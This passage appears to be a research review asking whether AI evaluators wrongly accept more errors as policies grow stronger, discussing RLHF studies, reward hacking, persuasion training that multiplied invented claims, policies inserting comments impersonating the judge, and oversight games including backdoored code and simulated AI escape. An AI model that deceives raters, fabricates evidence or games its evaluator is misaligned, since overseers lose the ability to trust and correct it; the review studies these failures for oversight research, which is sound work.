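If training only selects among errors a policy already makes, false acceptance has a ceiling, and researchers could estimate it by studying the policy before training. There may be no such ceiling if training also teaches the policy new ways to get past its evaluator.

Evidence for selection comes from small coding models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on programming exercises with about three tests each. Otherwise identical runs used a separate set of about 100 tests per exercise. In the main model family, about 48% of the programs that the weak tests wrongly rewarded had real bugs, and the rest reflected problems with the tests. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. Wrongly rewarded programs were as common in the first steps as later in the 400-step runs, and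 did not become more common when training continued to 800 steps. Accuracy on new exercises was almost as high after training on the weak tests as after training on the larger set.

These results count against a fast runaway at this scale. They do not rule out rising false acceptance, which can occur when the rate of accepted errors holds steady while total errors fall. In the invented example without a critic, accepted wrong outputs make up 13% of all outputs before selection and 13.5% after it, while false acceptance rises from 26% to 65%.

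Training can also make a policy more responsive to its evaluator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on documents with opposite messages. One set described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and a user or developer who preferred another, and the other set swapped these preferences. Later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more often. The researchers used the same method to test honesty, and found that whether the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty affected a late checkpoint's honesty much more than an early one's.

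A policy like this could use what it has learned about raters to produce errors they miss, rather than having to find such errors by chance. But Højmark and colleagues measured which preferences the model followed, and no one in their experiment had to judge whether outputs were correct.

Experiments on persuasion come closer to rewarding a policy for being convincing. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. One model acted as the prosecutor and a larger one as the juror, and the prosecutor was rewarded essentially for raising the juror's estimate of the probability of conviction. When that estimate started at 10%, 100 training steps increased the average gain from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two prosecutor models. Claims with no basis in the evidence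 rose from about one per trial to more than six.

Sound logical argument, misrepresentation and invented evidence all went with larger shifts in belief, and the training rewarded them without distinguishing between them. The invented claims became easier to recognise when a model checked them against the evidence. The training therefore made falsehoods more frequent without making them subtler, which only partly supports the pessimistic view. A combination of guidance, honest examples and penalties for misleading tactics gave a better balance between persuasion and honesty, so the increase in falsehoods depends on what developers choose to reward.

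Studies of people suggest some caution about linking falsehood to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 29.7% of checkable claims were inaccurate in the conditions designed to be most persuasive, compared with 16.0% on average. But one model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims without being more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making many more claims. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect rating grew by 48%, to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. In both studies, pressure to please or persuade reduced honesty, but neither shows that evaluators accepted a larger share of wrong answers.

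### Stronger policies, same evaluator

False acceptance can also rise between policies that differ in general ability. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one AI rater accepted far more wrong mathematics solutions from a stronger model. The pattern held for nearly all of the 15 models they used as raters, and also for knowledge and reasoning questions. They compared policies on problems that every policy had got wrong at least once, so the strong policies' errors did not come from a separate set of harder problems.

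Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage as a rater over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as policies became stronger. For strong policies, keeping only the answers a rater accepted raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points with either rater.

This casts doubt on the hope that larger critics will keep up with stronger policies. A critic has to detect an error before it can explain it, and neither rater detected many of the strong policies' errors. But the experiment did not test critics, and both raters are now old models. It compared raters of different sizes but did not test a rater that improved along with the policy.

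Coding agents provide some evidence against this view. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the more capable models' scores fell less on the hidden tests. These models were better at working out what the specification was for, though even the strongest scored somewhat lower on the hidden tests.

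Both results can be right. The gap in *SpecBench* shrinks when a policy makes fewer errors, even if the remaining ones are harder to catch, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked only at wrong answers. How a policy became strong also matters. A generally more capable model may have less need of shortcuts, while further training on an imperfect reward reinforces them. An experiment that treats model size and training steps as one scale could mix these two opposite effects.

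Limited time is a separate reason to expect raters to fall behind. Wen and colleagues' raters had three to ten minutes. Developers can pay for longer reviews, but checking gets more expensive as outputs get longer and more complex. Zhang cites a measurement by Zhao and colleagues in which the verification gap for coding agents widened by 28 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code size. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

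### Contests between models

Experiments with people are too expensive to repeat at many levels of policy strength. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) covered more levels by using language models as the players on both sides. In each game, a model called Houdini tries to defeat oversight and a model called the Guard tries to stop Houdini.

They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has rating *E*<sub>G</sub> and Houdini has rating *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

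*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1, so its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. At 200 points behind, its chance is about 24%.

Each model had a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, and separate ratings for its skill as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues proposed that skill in a game depends on general rating *g* in three stages:

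- For *g* below *g*₁, skill stays at a low level *E*₁, because the model can't really play.
- Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line, *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁).
- For *g* above *g*₂, skill stays at a high level *E*₂, because there is nothing left to gain.

A simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly showed both plateaus and the slope between them. In the oversight games, the researchers matched Guards against Houdinis and chose the ratings that best predicted the observed win rates. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the ratings to resampled data 200 times. They used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, to decide whether to model each game with one plateau, both or neither.

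They then used the fitted lines to study nested oversight, a plan in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that one rating point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides, and that Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger then succeeds 9% of the time in one step, and 24% × 24%, or about 6%, in two steps of 200 points. If the game instead favours the Guard by 400 points, overseeing the same model succeeds 50% of the time in one step and about 58% in two. Intermediate overseers therefore help only when the game favours the Guard.

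The last column of the table gives the estimated success with the best number of steps when the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
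| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate flaw in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated scenario | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

These figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and the estimates assume that the fitted lines continue without reaching a plateau. If that assumption holds, the figures look bad for oversight. Even the debate result is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Success falls further as the gap grows.

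The curves for single games are less uniformly unfavorable to the evaluator, and they are more useful for thinking about human raters. A person does not improve when a new model comes out, so the Guard's curve for people is flat and the result depends on whether Houdini improves. A fixed rater would therefore do worse as models get stronger in Mafia and Backdoor Code, but not in Debate or Wargames.

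Even in Backdoor Code, false acceptance did not rise, since Guards were no more likely to miss a working flaw when a more capable model had written it. Houdini's flaw had to pass the program's original tests and still produce a wrong output on a chosen input. More capable models managed this more often, which accounts for their higher win rates. A win rate combines the ability to produce a working flaw with the ability to hide it, and only the second concerns false acceptance. The win rate also leaves out false rejections, because only the Guards' verdicts on flawed programs counted, so a Guard that flagged every program would have won.

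Contests like these can test whether a proposed relationship holds across many pairs of models and show which tasks favor the overseer. They provide less evidence about the selection argument, because Engels and colleagues told the models to act as adversaries and never trained a Houdini on the Guards' verdicts. Errors that a model makes on instruction may differ from those that remain after thousands of training steps.

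Some of what limits AI raters probably limits people too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people and models flawed chains of reasoning and found that both had the most trouble noticing missing steps. Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, a missing step leaves nothing in the text to point to. But the models' performance also depended on how the researchers phrased the question, so even a matched comparison can misjudge what a model can detect. People, unlike models, also get tired and can run out of time when they have only ten minutes. To place human raters on the same scale, researchers would need people to play the Guard against the same range of Houdinis, with a fixed time limit.

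## The view that existing experiments have not isolated the effect

Both previous views treat the rise in false acceptance that Wen and colleagues measured as a result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They accept that training on human approval gives a policy an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the best-known experiment shows how much this incentive affects a policy when developers train on ratings from hired evaluators. They think faults in the training set-up probably inflated the effect.

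### A reading task without most of the reading

To extend the study, Chandna and colleagues first reran its reading experiment with the general reward model. Training reward again rose while correctness fell slightly. But each trained policy also chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues released chose B in 88.5% of cases. A policy that always picks the same letter isn't using the question to choose, so it can raise its reward only by changing the argument.

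The behaviour came from the training code, which cut the policy's input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of a typical passage, although the model could take 4,096. To estimate how many questions this made unanswerable, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each story in full and in shortened form, and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. Given the full story, GPT-4o chose the right option 95% and 92% of the time, respectively, so it understood the stories well enough for its estimate to be credible.

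These figures imply a low ceiling on accuracy. If a share *p* of two-option questions is answerable and the policy has to guess the rest, the best it can expect is

*p* + (1 − *p*)/2

With *p* between 11.4% and 13.6%, that comes to 56–57%. Hints in the wording of the options could raise this figure somewhat, but the policy had little to gain from reading carefully.

The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. In an invented example, a question asks why a captain abandoned ship, and the explanation comes on the sixth page. The policy has only the first page and guesses that there was a mutiny. It can then make up a quotation about an angry crew, and the reward model has no text to check it against. The quotation won't lower the policy's score and may raise it. Training in this setup can make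 the policy more convincing but not more accurate.

Truncation was milder in the programming task, where about two-thirds of the problem descriptions stayed complete. A policy that cannot read the end of a description might add branches for cases the missing text rules out, which would make its programs harder to follow. But the reward still carried information about correctness, because a program that failed either of its two tests was certainly wrong. In the longer, online version of *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect on programming.

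### What the reruns changed

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a longer context window, so they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and asked the policy to reason before answering, whereas the original prompt had asked for the answer first. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, the training reward rose with it, and the policy's answers became fairly evenly split between A and B.

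Most of this improvement probably came from using the story. Some could have come from learning the format, because many responses early in training reached the length limit before giving an answer, but a policy that guesses can't get much past 50% just by completing more answers.

In a further run, they restored the original limits on information, giving the policy shortened stories and the reward model no stories, but kept the new model and prompts. Correctness stayed close to chance. Reward hacking, which they define as training reward rising while correctness falls, did not return.

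| Model and prompts | Stories cut or missing | Full stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reward rises, correctness about 52% → 50% | Not run |
| New | Correctness near chance, no reward hacking | Reward rises, correctness 49% → 72% |

The bottom row shows that the full stories let the policy learn the task. The left column shows that changing the model and prompts was enough to remove the reward hacking even without the stories. This conflicts with the critics' summary, which attributes the hacking entirely to the missing information. The missing stories may have been necessary for the hacking, but they were not sufficient to produce it with the new model and prompts.

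Chandna and colleagues did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. Each run with full stories took eight A100 processors about three days, and they could do only one run at a time. They argue that separating the two changes would at best show whether the original result is fragile because it depends on an old model or because it disappears with slightly more realistic prompts.

For an experiment on policy strength, however, the difference matters. Llama-3.1-8B is a stronger model than Llama-2-7B, so if the change of model removed the hacking, that would be slight evidence that hacking becomes less common as policies become more capable. If the new prompts removed it, we learn nothing about capability from the result. The prompts also describe a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word. If the checker was working in the run with missing stories,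 the reward model could still recognise invented quotations, and this alone might have reduced the reward for them.

The reruns covered one of the study's three settings. Chandna and colleagues see no reason why the task-specific reward model would behave better, since it also learned without the stories, but they did not train a policy against it. They also did not run a human study. They reason that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so a set-up without reward hacking should not produce evaluator deception.

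That inference is too strong. False acceptance can rise while correctness improves, as the selection argument shows. The repaired policy still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and nobody has measured how many of those answers a rater with three minutes would accept. The faults in training also don't invalidate what Wen and colleagues observed in human raters, who did have the full story. The critique offers an explanation of how the policy learned to write such convincing arguments, and a reason to doubt that better-designed training would have the same effect.

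### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues answered in a section of *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* as posted online in December 2025. They describe their experiment as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers train under chosen conditions to study a failure. They wanted to know what happens to human evaluators when supervision is flawed, so they regard the flaws in the reward as part of the design. Some flaws were synthetic, like the two-test rule for programs, and others came from real human preferences.

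They maintain that the deception itself was unintended, because they did not prompt the policy to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that if every exploitable reward counted as intentional elicitation, the label would also cover ordinary preference models and scores such as ROUGE. They also think the flaws in their rewards differ enough from the weaknesses of real evaluators for the effect on people to count as unintended.

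They say that withholding the story is realistic because it imitates a rater who has too little time to check a long article against every answer. Earlier experiments on debate also used judges without access to the full text. They add that truncation is common in popular reinforcement-learning software, including the library they used, and that many companies may lack the computing power for long inputs even if the leading developers have it. They accept that people may disagree about where unintended behaviour begins, and they think it is useful to study how details such as truncation affect the deception of people.

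The defence of intent is reasonable, because nobody told the policy to mislead. A faulty reward can produce misleading behaviour its designers did not want. But Wen and colleagues originally presented their work as a study of "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted it with experiments that use rewards designed to be hacked. They did not mention in the paper that the reward model was not given the stories. Readers would therefore have taken the measured increase as an estimate for normal training, and describing the experiment as a model organism gives up much of that claim.

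The comparison with hurried raters is partly right. Raters who had the story for three minutes evidently got little from it, since they were wrong about the original policy's answers more than 40% of the time, and guessing would have made them wrong about half the time. But a hurried rater can still search the passage for a suspicious quotation, and the reward model could not. The task-specific reward model was also trained on judgments from people who had been told to take as long as they needed. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges without the full text in that earlier work had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The reward model learned to imitate their verdicts without this help.

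Raters' shortage of time also doesn't justify withholding the story from the policy. The only justification in the reply is that truncation is common. That may be true in general, but this cut makes seven out of eight questions unanswerable, and a developer who saw accuracy stay near 50% on a two-option task would probably investigate. The experiment is still informative about what can happen if nobody investigates.

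### Reward hacking with nothing withheld

A more recent experiment shows that a policy can learn to exploit its evaluator even when both have all the information they need. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions, and the reward was the average of eight verdicts. The judge always received the complete question and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

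The reward rose throughout training, but correctness peaked at about 73% and then declined. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth, as the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Comments impersonating the judge appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

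As a comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same starting policy on whether its final answer was correct. Its accuracy peaked at about 77%, so it could have learned more than it did from the judge. This answers the main objection to the reading experiment, because neither missing information nor an impossible task can explain why accuracy fell. The result is weaker evidence about people, because a comment such as "The judge is convinced" might sway a language model but make a human rater suspicious.

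The study also trained a critic together with the policy, which nobody has yet done with human raters. The critic argued that each solution was wrong and received more reward when the judge agreed. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and did not collapse, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. This supports the view that a critic can keep up with the policy if developers train them together.

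However, the runs with a critic differed from those without one in other ways. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter when they added the critic, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. By any given step, the policy had therefore been optimised much less for the judge's approval, which may explain some of the delay in hacking. The researchers do not report a run without a critic at the reduced rate. They also had to limit the length of critiques, because long ones led the judge to reject almost every solution in preliminary runs.

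### Controls for a later experiment

These disputes suggest three checks that researchers should make before they attribute a rise in false acceptance to policy strength.

**The task has to be answerable from the policy's input.** Researchers should take the exact text that reaches the policy, after any truncation, and ask a capable model or an unhurried person to solve a sample of the tasks from it. They should repeat this with the complete source, as Chandna and colleagues did, to tell whether failures come from a missing passage or a weak solver. The share of answerable tasks gives a ceiling, like the one calculated above, against which to compare the policy's progress. For programs, researchers should also check the output limit. If the reference solutions do not fit within it, the policy may be unable to write a correct program even when it has the whole description.

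**The reward has to detect correctness.** In a two-option task, researchers can have the starting policy write an argument for each option, then count how often the reward gives the argument for the correct option a higher score. A result near 50% means that the reward contains almost no information about which option is correct. A perfect result would also be unsuitable, because the experiment studies what happens when evaluators make mistakes. Ideally, the reward would make about as many errors as the raters it imitates, and on similar outputs.

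A reward model that is given the source doesn't necessarily use it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one test, a policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model chose the best. This selection raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When the researchers deleted the question from the reward model's input, accuracy was still 66.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on the question.

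This may be partly because a mathematical solution usually repeats the important facts from the question. Xu and colleagues therefore paired solutions with the wrong questions and changed the numbers in the questions. Both changes affected the scores more than deleting the question did, which suggests that the reward models mainly checked whether the text was consistent. A reading experiment could use the same tests by removing the story, replacing it with another, and altering the sentence that settles the answer. If the reward model uses the story, altering that sentence should reverse its preference between the two options. A model that checks only whether quotations appear in the story would pass the replacement test but could still reward selective quotation.

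**A second policy should train on the true reward.** It should have the same starting model, inputs, length limits and number of steps as the main policy, so that the two differ only in what earns reward. If *F*<sub>rater</sub> is the false acceptance rate after training on imitated ratings and *F*<sub>true</sub> the rate after training on gold labels, the difference

*F*<sub>rater</sub> − *F*<sub>true</sub>

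estimates how much of the false acceptance comes from flaws in the reward. Comparing the main policy only with its own starting point would mix this with the effect of training in general, since a policy that improves honestly may also be left with errors that are harder to spot.

In the programming task, Wen and colleagues also trained a policy on the full tests, and comparing the two policies gives the best defence of their result there. If both training runs truncated descriptions and programs at the same lengths, truncation alone can't explain why false acceptance rose much more under the two-test rule than under the full tests. Truncation could still have made the two-test rule easier to exploit, so it would be worthwhile to repeat both runs without it.

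In the reading task, the same control is much less useful. Wen and colleagues took the improvement in correctness under the true reward as a sign that their training code worked. If that run also used the shortened stories, the policy could gain only a few percentage points before it reached the ceiling. As noted earlier, it also received no reward for its arguments. A fairer control would supply the full story and reward a persuasive argument only when the answer is correct. Both policies would then have a reason to argue well, but only one could be rewarded for arguing well for a wrong answer.

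## Which quantity has to grow faster

Even in a well-controlled experiment, the conclusion can depend on how researchers measure the benefit of critiques. Suppose raters working alone accept 20% of a weaker policy's wrong outputs and 40% of a stronger policy's, while raters with critiques accept 10% and 25%. Critiques lower the false acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for the weaker policy and 15 for the stronger one, so they seem more useful against the stronger policy. But they remove half of the weaker policy's false acceptances and only 37.5% of the stronger policy's, so by this measure they seem less useful against the stronger policy.

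### The same results on different scales

Statisticians often use the odds ratio instead. The odds of accepting a wrong output are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it. For the weaker policy, the odds are 10/90 with critiques and 20/80 without, a ratio of 0.44. For the stronger policy, they are 25/75 with critiques and 40/60 without, a ratio of 0.50. A ratio of 1 would mean that critiques made no difference, so on this scale they were slightly less effective for the stronger policy.

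These measures cover only wrong outputs, and a stronger policy usually produces fewer of them. If wrong outputs fall from 50% to 10% of the total, assisted raters accept 5 errors per 100 outputs from the weaker policy and 2.5 from the stronger one, even though the share of errors they accept rises from 10% to 25%.

| Quantity | Weaker policy | Stronger policy | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
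| False acceptance with critiques | 10% | 25% | Whether to train on assisted verdicts |
| Assistance effect | 10 points | 15 points | Whether to pay for critiques |
| Share of false acceptances removed | 50% | 37.5% | Whether the critic needs improving |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 0.50 | How to pool results from tasks with different base rates |
| Errors accepted with critiques, per 100 outputs | 5 | 2.5 | Whether to release the outputs that raters approve |

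A developer who trains on assisted verdicts needs the first quantity because it is the chance that a wrong output earns a reward. To decide whether critiques are worth their cost, the developer must also know how many outputs are wrong, since the critic reviews correct ones too. In this example, critiques prevent 5 errors per 100 outputs from the weaker policy but only 1.5 per 100 from the stronger one, even though the assistance effect is larger for the stronger policy.

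The share of false acceptances removed is most useful to people building critics. If a critic exposes a fixed fraction of the errors that raters would otherwise miss, this share stays constant however many they miss. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, recommends a multiplicative scale for a similar reason when one cause acts after another. But relative measures depend on whether researchers count misses or catches. Critiques raise the share of errors caught from 80% to 90% for the weaker policy, a relative gain of 12.5%, and from 60% to 75% for the stronger one, a gain of 25%. Counting catches instead of misses therefore reverses the conclusion about which policy critiques help with more. The odds ratio avoids this problem because switching from misses to catches only replaces it with its reciprocal.

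Epidemiologists have argued about such cases for decades. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) discusses a study of asbestos, smoking and lung cancer, in which one exposure alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, the other by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. The combined figure would be about 221 if the two effects multiplied and 30.9 if they added. The exposures therefore seem to weaken each other on the multiplicative scale and to act roughly independently on the additive scale.

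A finding that the benefit of critiques "changes with policy strength" is hard to interpret unless researchers name the scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. But if critiques reduced false acceptance for a weak policy and increased it for a strong one, the reversal would appear on every scale. Whether the assisted rate rises or falls with policy strength doesn't depend on the scale either, since a rise from 10% to 25% is also a rise in odds and in logarithms. The most direct way to test whether critiques offset the growth in false acceptance is therefore to check whether the assisted rate rises.

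### Better discrimination or greater strictness

Critiques can lower false acceptance by helping raters tell wrong outputs from correct ones, or by making raters more reluctant to accept any output. Suppose unassisted raters accept 40% of the stronger policy's wrong outputs and 90% of its correct ones, while assisted raters accept 25% and 80%. The assisted raters also reject twice as many correct outputs, 20% instead of 10%.

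Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. It assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of correctness, which can be stronger or weaker. The impressions from wrong outputs follow a bell curve, and those from correct outputs follow another of the same width, centred higher. The rater accepts every output whose impression exceeds some threshold. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

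*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of correct outputs that raters accept and *F* is the false acceptance rate. The function *z* gives the point on a standard bell curve that has the stated proportion below it. The two arms come out almost equal:

- Unassisted: *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.40) = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53
- Assisted: *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.25) = 0.84 + 0.67 = 1.51

Strictness, *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2, rises from −0.51 to −0.08. In this model, critiques made the raters stricter without improving their discrimination, and a developer might have achieved the same result by telling them to accept less readily. If false acceptance had fallen to 25% while raters still accepted 90% of correct outputs, *d′* would have risen to 1.96. The lower ratings that assisted raters gave in Saunders and colleagues' study could likewise reflect either greater strictness or better discrimination.

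Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this theory to people who received advice from an AI system on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. Across ten datasets, when the advice contradicted people's own first judgment, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Under the formulas above, these averages give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a strictness of about 0.6, so people discriminated poorly and resisted advice in general. In four of the datasets, some people also received explanations of the advice, with no consistent improvement in discrimination. Critiques may work better because they attack an answer, while these explanations mostly supported the AI's. The result is still a reason to measure discrimination rather than assume that more information improves it.

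When researchers compare policies, a change in *c* does not necessarily mean that raters changed their standards. A stronger policy may make all its outputs more convincing, correct or not, and raters with a fixed threshold would then accept more of both. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this with AI raters, which accepted far more of the wrong solutions from stronger models and slightly more of the correct ones. Both error rates are needed to calculate *d′*, which is sensitive to small changes in acceptance rates near 100%. For example, if the rater whose false acceptance rose from 32% to 83% accepted a hypothetical 90% of correct solutions throughout, its *d′* would fall from 1.75 to 0.33. If its acceptance of correct solutions instead rose from 90% to 99%, *d′* would fall only to 1.37.

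Confidence ratings provide a check that relies less on bell curves. Wen and colleagues counted any confidence above 50% as acceptance, but researchers could recalculate both error rates by counting only 100%. If critiques improve discrimination, assisted raters should accept fewer wrong outputs than unassisted raters at thresholds where both accept the same share of correct ones. In that study, the increase after RLHF in wrong programs that raters accepted was mainly at 75% confidence, whereas for reading questions it was at 100%. Counting only 100% confidence would therefore have blocked much of the increase in programming, but it would also have rejected correct programs that raters were only 75% sure about. The payment scheme discouraged raters from answering 50%, so their ratings are more trustworthy as an ordering than as probabilities.

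In small samples, raters may accept every correct output, which makes *d′* infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs. Fifty acceptances out of 50 then count as 50.5 out of 51, or 99%.

### What the gap between approval and correctness leaves out

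Researchers sometimes compare how often raters approve a policy's outputs with how often the outputs are correct. If approval rises faster than correctness, the policy seems to be getting better at misleading people. To see what this gap measures, let *q* be the share of outputs that are correct and *R* the false rejection rate. Raters approve the correct outputs they do not reject, plus the wrong ones they accept:

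approval = *q*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *q*)*F*

Subtracting *q* from both sides gives

approval − *q* = (1 − *q*)*F* − *qR*

The gap is the share of all outputs that raters wrongly accept minus the share they wrongly reject. The two kinds of error cancel, so a gap of zero can mean that raters make no mistakes or that they make many of both kinds.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula to study bias in AI raters. If raters accept 30% of incorrect outputs and reject 10% of correct ones, the approval rate overstates correctness when less than 75% of outputs are correct and understates it when more than 75% are. The gap, approval rate minus correctness, therefore falls as a policy improves, even if the raters' error rates stay the same. If the gap stays flat while correctness rises, at least one of the error rates must have changed.

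The false acceptance rate can rise sharply while the gap between approval and correctness stays the same. Suppose a policy improves from 50% to 80% correct and approval rises from 60% to 90%, so the gap stays at 10 points. If raters reject 10% of correct outputs throughout, then out of every 100 outputs, they accept 15 of the weaker policy's 50 wrong ones (30%) and 18 of the stronger policy's 20 (90%).

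The formula also helps interpret published results. With the general reading reward in Wen and colleagues' study, approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8, so the gap between them grew by 11.2. The overall error rate, which is the sum of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, rose by 7.4 points. If these figures come from the same judgments, raters wrongly accepted 9.3 more outputs per 100 after training and wrongly rejected 1.9 fewer. Only 1.8 more outputs per 100 were wrong, so most of the increase in wrong acceptances came from raters accepting a larger share of wrong outputs. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* documents training faults that limit what these results show about ordinary RLHF, but the faults do not affect the arithmetic.

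When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward, correctness rose more than approval did, so the gap between them narrowed. For reading questions, part of this narrowing may have come from additional wrong rejections, because an "unsure" verdict on a correct answer counts as a wrong rejection.

A researcher who knows both error rates can solve the formula for *q* and estimate correctness from the approval rate alone, but the error rates have to come from the policy under study. In the example above, applying the weaker policy's error rates to the stronger policy would give an estimated correctness of (0.90 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 100%, when the true figure is 80%.

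Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this kind of error can even reverse a comparison between two models. The study measured how well AI raters judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. On biology questions, one rater scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which means it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Assuming that the rater's error rates were the same for both models could produce a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. An experiment on policy strength therefore needs to measure the rater's error rates again at each level of strength.

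### Harder questions among the remaining errors

As a policy improves, it may stop making mistakes on easy questions but keep making them on hard ones. If errors on hard questions are also harder for raters to catch, false acceptance will rise even though the policy has not become more misleading on any question.

In an invented example, a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Raters accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever policy wrote them. A weak policy gets 40 of each wrong, so raters accept 8 + 24 = 32 of its 80 wrong answers, or 40%. A stronger policy gets 10 easy and 30 hard questions wrong, so raters accept 2 + 18 = 20 of its 40 wrong answers, or 50%.

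A policy can improve without this happening. If the policy in the example had halved its errors on both easy and hard questions, the mix would have stayed the same. Instead, it removed 75% of its errors on easy questions and only 25% on hard ones. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) proves more generally that when two causes affect whether a case enters the analysis, the direction of the resulting bias depends on how their effects combine on the ratio scale. Here the causes are policy strength and question difficulty, and an output enters the analysis only if it is wrong.

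Whether researchers should remove this effect depends on what they want to know. A developer who wants to know how often errors will get past raters needs the full 50%. But a researcher who wants to know whether stronger policies write more convincing wrong answers should compare answers to similar questions. (The selection argument described earlier is separate, because it concerns which wrong answers a policy learns to give to the same question.)

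Wen and colleagues handled this problem by calculating false acceptance only on questions that both policies got wrong. In the invented example, if the weak policy fails every question that the stronger one fails, both fail 10 easy and 30 hard questions. The rate is then 50% for both policies, which is correct, since neither is more misleading. But the result applies mainly to hard questions and may miss a change on easier ones. With several strength levels, researchers must either use a different set of questions for each pair of policies or keep only the few that every policy failed. Questions with incorrect gold labels also accumulate among these shared failures, because even a perfect policy is marked wrong on them.

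Zhou and colleagues kept more questions by sampling 64 solutions per question from each model and requiring only that each model fail at least once. A strong model's rare error on an easy question can then count as much as a weak model's usual error. This method is suitable for comparing how detectable errors are, but it overrepresents errors that users of the strong model would seldom see.

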